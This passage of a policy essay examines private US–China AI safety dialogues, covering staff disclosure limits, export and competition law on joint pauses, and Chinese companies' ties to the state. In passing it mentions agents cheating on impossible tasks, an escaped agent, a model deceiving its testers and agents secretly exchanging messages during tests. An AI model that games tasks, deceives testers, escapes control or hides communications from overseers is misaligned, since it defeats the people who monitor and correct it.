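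Limiting company staff to general concepts would remove most of their value to the dialogues. A professor can explain why agents might cheat on an impossible task, but staff are useful mainly because they know the details, such as which alarm went off and why nobody acted on it. Organisers therefore have to separate operational details, which help people respond to accidents, from technical details, which help people train models. The two are not always easy to tell apart during a conversation.

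Guest and colleagues don't think organisers should exaggerate the risk. Researchers who want to spread an idea can already publish it, and those who want to keep one secret will probably be careful at a dialogue, especially with Chinese participants present. This argument was stronger in 2023, when leading American developers had fewer unpublished methods to protect. It also assumes that people notice what they reveal. A researcher who would never publish a training method might still hint at it while explaining why her team abandoned a test.

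### Six things an employee might say

Suppose a safety researcher from an American developer is talking to engineers from several Chinese companies at a private dialogue in Singapore. The table shows how a cautious lawyer might sort six things she could tell them.

| What she might tell them | Can she say it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A result from her company's published hacking tests | Yes | Anyone can already read it |
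| Her opinion that engineers on duty should be able to stop a test | Yes | It reveals nothing about her employer |
| How often her company's safety monitors raise false alarms | After clearance | It is confidential, but gives little help in building a better model |
| A dangerous failure that her company found in a test and has not published | After clearance | The company may want others to check for it, but the details could include controlled technology |
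| A weakness in a widely used program that nobody has repaired | No | A listener could use it to attack people who run the program |
| A training method that makes agents work better in teams | No | It is a trade secret and would spread capabilities |

The two statements she can make freely can still cause trouble, because listeners ask follow-up questions. If an engineer asks her why the published score was so low, the honest answer may involve the secret training method. Her listeners may also guess where the problem is if she discusses failures in hacking and biology but declines to discuss failures in persuasion. It is safer to agree beforehand that she won't discuss any unpublished failures than to refuse one question at a time.

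For clearance, a manager must approve, the company must decide whether to share the information, and its lawyers must check whether export rules apply to the technical details and the people who will hear them. For the unpublished failure, the simplest solution may be to publish a short description. The false-alarm rate could go into a written note, so the researcher knows exactly which figure she can give.

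The researcher can't disclose the unrepaired weakness at the dialogue, but should report it privately to whoever maintains the program, even if that company is Chinese. US export rules on hacking tools exempt people who report a flaw to those responsible for fixing it. China's rules are stricter. Regulations in force since September 2021 forbid sharing undisclosed flaws in network products with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese engineer therefore could not legally tell the American researcher about such a flaw in a Chinese router, even with good intentions.

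What staff can say also changes with time. In June 2026 an OpenAI employee would have needed permission to mention the agents' message board, but after the company published its account in August, anyone could discuss it. A vulnerability can become an ordinary teaching example once users have installed the fix. Participants can therefore speak much more frankly six months after an incident than the week after it, though the lessons may come too late for a developer with the same problem.

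### Why the Chatham House Rule does not help

The Chatham House Rule does not move any of these statements into a safer category, because it conceals who spoke but lets listeners use what they heard. If the researcher describes the training method, a listener can apply it at his own company the next day without breaking the rule. Export law depends on whether the information reached a foreign national, so hiding her name makes no difference there either.

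The rule may even weaken a company's legal position. A trade secret stays protected only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, which is hard to reconcile with telling it to people who are free to use it. A confidentiality agreement would be stricter, but it might be hard to enforce against a state-backed institute in Beijing, and it would not replace an export licence.

Anonymity protects a speaker whose remark is lawful but unwelcome. An employee can criticise her industry's testing without being named in the press, provided the other participants don't identify her. But if her employer later accuses her of leaking a secret, she may have no official record of what she said. Keeping her own list of cleared points would protect her better.

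### Whether the remaining material is worth a seat

An employee who can only repeat published results adds little, because an academic could read the same documents and would often be freer to discuss their own unpublished work. The case for inviting company staff therefore depends mostly on statements that need clearance, a few of which could be very useful. For example, if three companies explained how often their monitors raised false alarms and how long engineers took to check them, developers in both countries could set more realistic rules for pausing a test.

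Singer wants the two countries to compare how they organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave before its release. The subject would suit this kind of preparation because company staff could discuss who should be on a red team and when it should start work without describing the attacks that succeed. He would also exclude the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. The remaining discussion would still be useful, since a badly organised team can miss a danger even if its members are technically skilled.

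US export rules restrict what an American employee tells a Chinese engineer but not what she hears from him, so she doesn't need a licence to take his ideas back to her team. She still has to avoid inviting him to reveal secrets, particularly if they meet in China.

Preparation takes company time, and some employers will decide that a private dialogue isn't worth the effort. A company that won't clear anything beyond its public documents should give its seat to an academic. But if it will approve even four or five useful facts about how its safeguards work in practice, its employee can add something an academic can't. The organiser should ask which facts the company will approve before sending the invitation.

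## Competition law when rival developers meet

Competition law matters little when an Anthropic researcher talks to a Tsinghua professor. It matters more if an engineer from OpenAI or DeepSeek joins them, because it bars rival companies from agreeing to limit output, delay products or restrict research. Rivals can also break the law just by exchanging competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts, such as prices, launch dates or research plans, that would let them adjust their conduct to one another's.

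Safety talks can reach competitively sensitive subjects without anyone intending it. Suppose two researchers from rival companies agree over dinner that nobody should release a model until testers have had three months with it. They may be thinking only of biological weapons, but their customers would wait longer for new models, and neither company would have to worry about the other launching first. A court can infer an agreement from what people said and what their companies did next, even if nobody wrote anything down. Attending in a personal capacity would not help much if the researchers' employers acted on what they reported back.

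### The American, European and Chinese tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US competition law of 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, meaning companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

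Courts usually judge a standalone exchange of information under the rule of reason. They look at how recent and specific the information is and how many companies compete. The last factor counts against frontier developers because there are so few of them. The Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations of the Sherman Act, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. Injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

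Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competing. Its examples of prohibited conduct include limiting "technical development". Companies can defend an agreement if they prove that it improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

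A single meeting can be enough to breach EU competition law. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that receives sensitive information from a rival and stays in the market is presumed to have used it. An employee who hears a rival's launch date should therefore object openly, since silence could count against her employer. Conveners can be liable too. The European Commission fined AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that organised meetings for a chemicals cartel but sold no chemicals, and the court upheld the fines in 2015.

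China's Anti-Monopoly Law, last revised in 2022, forbids competitors to fix prices, limit output, divide markets or restrict the development of new technology and products. It allows exceptions for joint research and for public-interest aims such as energy conservation and disaster relief. Companies relying on these exceptions must also show that they have not severely restricted competition and that consumers benefit. The law does not mention AI safety, though a Chinese developer could try to argue that safety is a public-interest aim. Fines range from 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales.

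American, EU and Chinese competition law can all apply to a conversation held elsewhere. The Sherman Act covers foreign conduct that has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce. EU law applies if companies carry out their agreement in the EU, or if it will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects there. China's law covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market. An agreement in Singapore to delay models that companies sell worldwide could meet all three tests, and Singapore also has its own competition law. Anthropic has a weaker connection to the Chinese market than most developers because it refuses Chinese customers.

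### How carmakers' technical talks became a cartel

In July 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) had run a cartel in technical meetings about cleaner diesel engines. Their engineers were working on a system that injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

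Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on the sizes of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use. According to the Commission, they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and the agreement removed their uncertainty about whether a rival would use it. All three admitted taking part. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

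The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, and it reduced the fines partly for that reason. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, namely standardising the AdBlue tank's filler opening, discussing quality standards for AdBlue and jointly developing dosing software.

The same distinction could apply to cooperation between AI developers. A common format for incident reports is like the standard filler opening, because each company can still compete to have fewer incidents. But if engineers from three developers assured one another that none would test for biological dangers longer than regulators required, they would be repeating the carmakers' mistake. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, warned in 2026 that a collective agreement not to deploy safety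 measures could bring accusations of this kind, according to *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a report on the French technology site Clubic.

The decision gives less guidance on rivals who agree to do more for safety than the law requires. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow some joint sustainability standards, provided each company remains free to go further. They were not written for AI, and a joint safety standard fits them more easily than a joint delay.

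### Four conversations

Suppose staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek attend the same private dialogue in Geneva. The table ranks four conversations they might have by their risk under competition law, leaving aside trade secrets and export rules.

| Conversation | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a published test | Very low | Rivals can already read it |
| Sharing a threat warning | Low | Defenders need the technical details, which reveal little about business plans |
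| Comparing launch dates | High | Each company could adjust its plans to its rivals' |
| Agreeing to pause training | Very high | Competitors would be limiting output and research together |

Discussing the published test becomes risky only if the companies also discuss what each will test next and when. A threat warning is safe while it stays technical. If OpenAI's staff describe the network addresses and malicious code that an escaped agent used, DeepSeek can check its own systems without learning anything about OpenAI's prices or products. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a September 2026 article on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' analyses, compares incident reports and warnings about model weaknesses to sharing information about cyber threats, which US authorities have long accepted.

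The warning would become legally riskier if the companies then decided together how to respond. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed to cut off a reseller that both suspected of helping a Chinese developer with distillation, their joint refusal could be an unlawful boycott, even though each is free to refuse to deal with the reseller on its own. The discussion would also be uncomfortable with a DeepSeek employee in the room.

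Knowing a rival's launch date rarely helps anyone make a model safer. If a DeepSeek engineer mentions that his company's next model will come out in March, OpenAI could hurry its own release or take its time, whichever suits it commercially. A developer worried that a rival's deadline will shorten safety testing can tell a government or an independent tester, who can ask each company separately. The tester must not pass the dates between the companies, because rivals can also coordinate through an intermediary.

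### Whether a joint pause could be lawful

No court has ruled on an agreement between developers to pause AI development. The most developed proposal for such an agreement comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, which would stop work on similar models. They would all resume once the danger had been investigated and the models met agreed safety thresholds.

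Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal contract to pause is riskiest, because a court could treat it as a plain limit on output and hold it illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

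To trust a pause, rival developers would want notice of failed tests, proof that the others had stopped, and penalties for cheating. These terms would also make the pause easier to attack in court, because they would help a plaintiff show that the developers had agreed to restrict themselves. Including Chinese developers would make the pause more valuable for safety, since fewer companies could race ahead, but it would also bring more of the market into the agreement.

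Safety may not be much of a defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early paper on how AI developers could prove their claims about safety, discussed the case but concluded that rivals could work together lawfully with the right controls, as long as they did not use safety as cover for harming consumers.

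Some competition lawyers are more optimistic about a slowdown. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, Clubic reported. He would defend them as ancillary restraints, limits that courts allow because a legitimate joint project needs them. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American consumer group, thought developers had hurt their own case by talking about slowing down when they could have proposed writing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence.

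Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, makes a similar distinction. A court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from joint investment in safety research by companies that still set their own timetables. Lawrence's argument seems strongest where a specific project exists. If two developers test each other's unreleased models, they might justify a promise not to release them until the tests finish. A general slowdown is harder to describe as a minor part of something else.

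Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy. Under current case law, they would have good reason to advise against a binding pause, even one that might eventually survive in court.

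### If a government asks for the agreement

American courts have already considered whether the Chinese government's wishes can excuse a cartel among Chinese companies. In 2005 American buyers of vitamin C sued Chinese manufacturers, claiming that the manufacturers had colluded since late 2001 to raise export prices and restrict supply. China's Ministry of Commerce told the court that Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate. The buyers replied with evidence that the coordination was voluntary, including China's statement to the World Trade Organization that it had stopped managing vitamin C exports.

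The trial judge did not accept the ministry's account. In 2013 a jury found Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical and its parent company liable, and the court ordered them to pay about $147 million. An appeals court reversed the judgment in 2016, reasoning that American judges had to accept a foreign government's reasonable explanation of its own law. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that judges should consider such an explanation respectfully but may weigh it against other evidence.

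The appeals court then reexamined the evidence and decided in 2021, by two votes to one, that Chinese law had required the companies to fix prices, so they could not have obeyed both countries' laws. It dismissed the case out of respect for China's laws, and the manufacturers' win became final after 17 years when the Supreme Court declined to hear another appeal in 2022. Because they won on the basis of a legal requirement, a Chinese developer that joined a pause after an official encouraged it at a dialogue would have a much weaker defence. An order that bound only Chinese companies would not protect American developers that joined them.

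Encouragement from the US government does not protect companies either. In 1940 American oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. Felstead points out that a statute ordering developers to stop at a certain level of danger would remove most of the problem, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. European law also excuses companies only when a government leaves them no real choice.

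A government can still ask each company separately. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which argues for new legislation, notes that a 2026 executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models. If officials want 60 days, OpenAI and Google can each agree without consulting the other. The legal risk arises if each agrees only because the other has promised the same.

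Participants have much more freedom if they only make recommendations to governments. In a 1961 case about railway companies that campaigned for laws against lorry operators, the US Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid rivals to seek legislation together, even if they hope it will hurt competitors. Staff from several developers could therefore jointly recommend that the US government require a pause. A recommendation to the Chinese government is less certain to be protected, because American courts have disagreed about whether this protection covers appeals to foreign governments, but advice that a government can ignore does not by itself limit anyone's output.

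The freedom to recommend policy to governments has two limits. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Their boycott was illegal even though they wanted legislation. By the same reasoning, developers may ask governments to order a pause but may not agree among themselves to pause in the meantime. The freedom to recommend also does not excuse participants who exchange launch plans while they draft the text.

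### US guidance and the proposed exemption

American companies have had less official guidance on these questions since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The agencies said court decisions and business practice had made them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*.

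The loss was mainly of general reassurance. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that the agencies had promised not to challenge collaborations whose members held no more than 20% of any affected market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would probably exceed that share in most markets for advanced AI. In February 2026 the agencies began a public inquiry into replacement guidelines, and several groups asked for guidance on AI safety in response. By September the Justice Department was reportedly considering such guidance.

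According to a joint policy statement from 2014, sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to break competition law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts such sharing. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, and that the House has voted to extend it to 2035. Neither the statement nor the Act was written for warnings about a model that deceives its testers without attacking anyone's network. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, but the answer may take months.

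Congress has considered a broader exemption. Representative Bob Latta offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to the annual defence bill in June. It would have protected companies that share information about serious AI dangers or coordinate delays. Latta and three other legislators introduced a revised version in both chambers on 23 July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of danger, including AI-assisted weapons, loss of human control, and theft or distillation by China and three other countries.

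Under the bill, companies could agree to delay training or release if they first told the Justice Department which danger they were addressing and how far the restriction went. They would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and almost solely to address that danger. The protection for sharing information would not cover prices or costs. The department could still ask a court to stop a coordinated delay likely to make the dangers worse overall. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists Google among the bill's supporters.

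It is unclear whether the exemption will become law. In mid-September Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that it had been added to the defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" it earlier in the year. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Congress had not settled the final bill by 1 December.

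The bill would protect a US–China dialogue less than a meeting of American companies. It takes its definition of a protected organisation from the 2015 law, which excludes foreign governments and bodies they direct and control. That could exclude a state-run Chinese laboratory, though a private developer such as DeepSeek might qualify. But the bill also treats some AI development by Chinese companies as a danger in itself, so an American company would take a risk by relying on the exemption to coordinate with one. Congress also cannot exempt anyone from European or Chinese law.

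American enforcers disagree less along party lines than one might expect. Ferguson, a Republican, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the combination to keep out challengers. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, also saw no need for special treatment. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under Biden, said existing law did not prohibit genuine safety cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who leads it now, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern.

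Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with each other. Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without one, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under the protection of a waiver. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

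### Whether fear of the law already stops useful talk

Just Security's article reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, noted that a 2025 joint safety test by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only publicly released models. It cited an argument that antitrust worries may limit work on unreleased ones.

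This evidence has weaknesses. Staff at an institute that helped with the bill wrote the article, and Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from more freedom. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have left unreleased models out of their test to protect trade secrets. Still, a lawyer who can't predict how a court will treat a conversation can easily avoid the risk by telling staff not to have it.

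Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, proposed legal reforms to encourage cooperation while keeping the main principles of competition law. ProMarket published a more sceptical article about an alliance that large technology companies formed to protect essential software from AI attacks. The article warned that even a well-intentioned private coalition risks breaking Section 1. Both positions are compatible with a narrow exemption for warnings, but they differ more on whether companies should have the power to jointly decide how fast AI develops.

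### Attendance is lawful, but some topics are not

Competition law does not stop rivals from meeting, and trade associations regularly bring them together. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks and had said so publicly. None of the three laws makes a similar conversation unlawful just because the other company is Chinese, so a developer that cites competition law to refuse every invitation is being more cautious than the law requires.

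Organisers can avoid most of the competition-law risk by inviting staff from only one developer, along with academics and former officials, but participants then lose the chance to compare how several companies handle the same failure. If two or more developers attend, the organisers need a lawyer's advice on the agenda, but they can still include published tests, past incidents and technical warnings.

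A safety dialogue loses almost nothing by leaving out launch dates, but it loses more by leaving out a joint pause, which some participants will consider the most important subject. Company staff can still explain how an inspector might check that a data centre has stopped training a model, how long a stop would have to last to be useful, and how a developer might cheat. They can put those points in a recommendation to both governments, which can order a pause without asking the companies to agree on one among themselves.

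## Whom Chinese company staff represent

When a DeepSeek engineer supports a recommendation at a dialogue, she might be giving her own opinion, her employer's or the Chinese government's. There is strong evidence that the state can compel a company to act, mixed evidence on whether it directs the positions a company takes from day to day, and almost no public evidence on whether officials tell individual participants what to say. These claims need separate evidence, but many Americans would assume the engineer was speaking for the government because Beijing has so much power over Chinese companies.

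### What the state can compel

Foreign critics most often cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. An intelligence officer could ask a developer's employee what she heard at a dialogue in Singapore, and the employee would find it hard to refuse or to tell anyone about the request. But a Tsinghua professor has the same duty, so Article 7 is no reason to exclude company staff in particular. The text of the law also doesn't show how often officials make such demands.

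The sale of Manus is a clearer case of the state overruling a company. Engineers at a Beijing start-up built the early versions of Manus, an AI agent that writes research reports and prepares presentations. In 2025 the company raised money from an American investor, closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal, according to *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. By then the authorities had summoned the two founders to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country.

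Beijing claimed authority over Meta's acquisition of Manus because the original company still existed in China, according to Mint's *China Bans Meta's Acquisition of Manus on National Security Grounds*. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a person briefed on the decision, who told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to undo, so the order was mainly a warning to others and a source of leverage before Trump's visit. But in August Manus announced that it had begun separating from Meta, according to Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*.

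The case is good evidence that Beijing can compel private AI companies, but also evidence against the idea that it runs them day to day. If officials had been making this company's ordinary business decisions, it would have been very unlikely to move abroad and sell itself to Meta without their permission.

Beijing can also prevent company staff from attending a dialogue. Some AI engineers at private companies have long had to report foreign travel. In May 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that selected founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials choose them partly for their importance to the country, so a researcher may need permission even if her manager doesn't. It is unclear how many people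 the restrictions cover.

By late September, officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) explains.

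These controls affect who attends the meetings. An engineer who comes to Singapore may have received official approval to travel, while a colleague with less welcome opinions did not. Approval does not mean that she has been told what to say, but she may fear that a careless remark will prevent her from getting it again.

### How far officials direct ordinary decisions

The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to support its activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the managers take them. In a private company, the party organisation has a weaker formal role, which is to promote party policy and encourage the company to obey the law. A private developer's party secretary may be powerful or may mostly organise study sessions, and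 outsiders can rarely tell which.

State ownership is easier to measure. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examined 15 companies that the government named "AI national champions" between 2017 and 2019. State bodies owned 6.17% of these companies on average and held no shares in ten of them, including Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba Cloud. The list is old and does not include DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot.

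The Chinese state can influence a company through a small stake. The state-owned operator China Mobile holds about 12% of iFlytek, which specialises in speech recognition, and nominates a member of the board committee that advises on strategy and research priorities. Some state investors hold a "golden share", often 1% of a company, which can carry a veto over important decisions. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. Personal ties also matter, such as those of Pony Ma of Tencent and Robin Li of Baidu, who have both held seats in national political bodies.

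Cheng and Lim conclude that the resulting influence is subtle. Executives learn what officials expect and adjust their plans, usually without a formal instruction. They relied on public documents, which they acknowledge can't reveal every channel of influence. But if Cheng and Lim are right, an engineer who repeats the official position could truthfully deny that anyone had given her orders, whether she sincerely holds that position or has learned that it is the safe thing to say.

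Companies also pressure officials. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and their models' answers were true and accurate, a standard no developer could have met. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that scholars publicly proposed changes while Baidu and other large companies quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final version in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

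Baidu's success shows that a leading developer can disagree with its regulator and try to change a rule. It does not show that Baidu could have defeated a determined government, because ChatGPT had just shown how far behind Chinese developers were, the economy was weak, and officials already wanted to help companies catch up. Singer and Sheehan add that companies were fairly free to set their own policies on the most serious AI risks, but may have become more cautious since DeepSeek's success in early 2025 brought closer official attention.

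Companies also have different ambitions from officials. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Chinese policymakers focus more on making models efficient and getting businesses to use them. This could matter at a dialogue, because an official interested mainly in factory robots may not have thought much about losing control of a self-improving system.

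### Safety promises and open models

Voluntary safety commitments are weaker evidence of independence than lobbying. Around January 2025, sixteen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, announced commitments similar to those that developers from several countries had made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. But an industry alliance with close ties to the Chinese industry ministry organised the announcement, so the companies may have been following an official preference.

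Zhipu went further by joining the Seoul commitments themselves. It promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 explaining which dangers would make it stop developing or releasing a model, but it missed the deadline. A Zhipu employee at a dialogue could usefully explain why. The company may have lacked staff, lost interest or waited for guidance from officials, and each reason would suggest a different way to get such a framework written.

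DeepSeek's researchers have also made a safety statement that did not favour their employer. In their 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, they warned that further training a publicly released model could weaken its built-in protections. An American critic of open-weight models makes the same argument. DeepSeek did not stop publishing its weights in response, but the warning shows that its staff can acknowledge the danger in print.

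Support for open models is harder to interpret because it suits both the companies and the state. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that other developers have made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Xi Jinping has also set out an open AI strategy, which *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) discusses. An Alibaba engineer who defends open release might be repeating national policy, protecting her employer's business or giving her own view of safety.

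Chinese companies have nevertheless disagreed about whether to release open models. In 2024 Baidu's Robin Li argued publicly that closed models would stay ahead, while Alibaba and others were already releasing open ones. Baidu released one of its main models openly in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its most powerful model as of September 2025. These look like commercial decisions, and officials evidently let companies make them.

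Chinese views on slowing AI development also vary. Officials have attacked the idea, but Sheehan and a Carnegie colleague found that people in China's technology and policy communities were sceptical of it without rejecting it outright. A company researcher might therefore discuss the conditions for a slowdown more openly than an American would expect from Foreign Ministry statements.

### Four organisations with different ties

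Chinese organisations have very different owners and sources of funding. The table compares three companies with the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

| Organisation | Known ties to the state | Reasons its interests may differ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Provincial officials reportedly screen its investors, and some staff have reportedly surrendered their passports | A private hedge fund started it |
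| Zhipu | It grew out of Tsinghua University, and city governments' funds have invested in it | It is listed in Hong Kong and sells to customers abroad |
| Alibaba | The internet regulator's fund has a stake in a subsidiary | It has private shareholders and a large foreign business |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | The central and Beijing governments fund it | Its scientists have their own reputations to protect |

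Guest and colleagues call the Beijing Academy quasi-governmental and doubt that the United States has an equivalent. Its staff are the most likely of the four groups to know what officials are considering, but they would also find it hardest to show that their views are independent. Zhipu is between the academy and an ordinary company, because public investors and university scientists helped build it.

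Ownership alone is a poor guide to whom a company's staff represent. DeepSeek began with private money, but its success made officials so protective that they reportedly told recruiters to stop approaching its staff. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in 2021 regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. Alibaba's staff therefore have reason to be careful about public criticism, whether or not the state owns shares in the company.

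American policy does not follow these differences closely. Global Times (2026) reported that the US government had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, while Amazon had begun selling access to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 through its cloud service. Zhipu has more visible state investment than DeepSeek and is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. A convener would learn more by asking about the organisation and the person's job than by relying on US government lists.

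### Whether employees speak on instruction

The most direct allegation of official instructions concerns a think tank. After its representative asked Anthropic in Singapore for access to Mythos, American officials said the Chinese government had almost certainly approved and directed the request, according to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*. They offered no public evidence. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said he was not familiar with the exchange. Even if the officials were right, the government would more naturally send such a request through a think tank that advises it than through an engineer at DeepSeek.

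No similar account exists of whom Chinese company staff represent, partly because few have attended the dialogues. None of the large Chinese firms took part in the Geneva meetings. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who criticised Anthropic on his blog, apparently wrote for himself, but attacking American companies in a Chinese-language blog post is a fairly safe way to express a personal opinion.

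Officials could influence a participant without giving her a message to deliver, by approving her travel, warning her about subjects to avoid or asking for a report when she returned. An engineer told only not to discuss chip supplies can speak honestly about almost everything else. One who must later report on the Americans may also speak honestly, but her listeners should be more careful about what they say.

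### Why state ties might help or harm

State ties could make a Chinese participant more useful, because an unofficial meeting has no effect unless someone takes its ideas home. Since DeepSeek's breakthrough, party leaders have invited prominent AI figures to high-level meetings, so the founder of a leading company might be able to describe a danger to someone who can act on it. A founder who came home convinced that AI agents had secretly exchanged messages during tests might achieve more in one conversation than a professor could with several articles.

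But most company staff don't have that kind of access, and what they report may reach only one part of the Chinese government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes responsibility for AI as divided among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the Foreign Ministry and the security services. None of them clearly has the job of evaluating the most advanced models. An Alibaba engineer's report might reach an industry official who knows her company but has no role in talks with Washington.

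Think tank scholars may be better placed than company staff to influence those talks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected expert opinions published around the May 2026 summit. It says these opinions help shape the Chinese debate but are not government policy. The experts worked at Tsinghua, Fudan and a foreign-policy institute, and none worked at a developer. Company staff are more likely to have an advantage in reaching technical regulators and their own managers.

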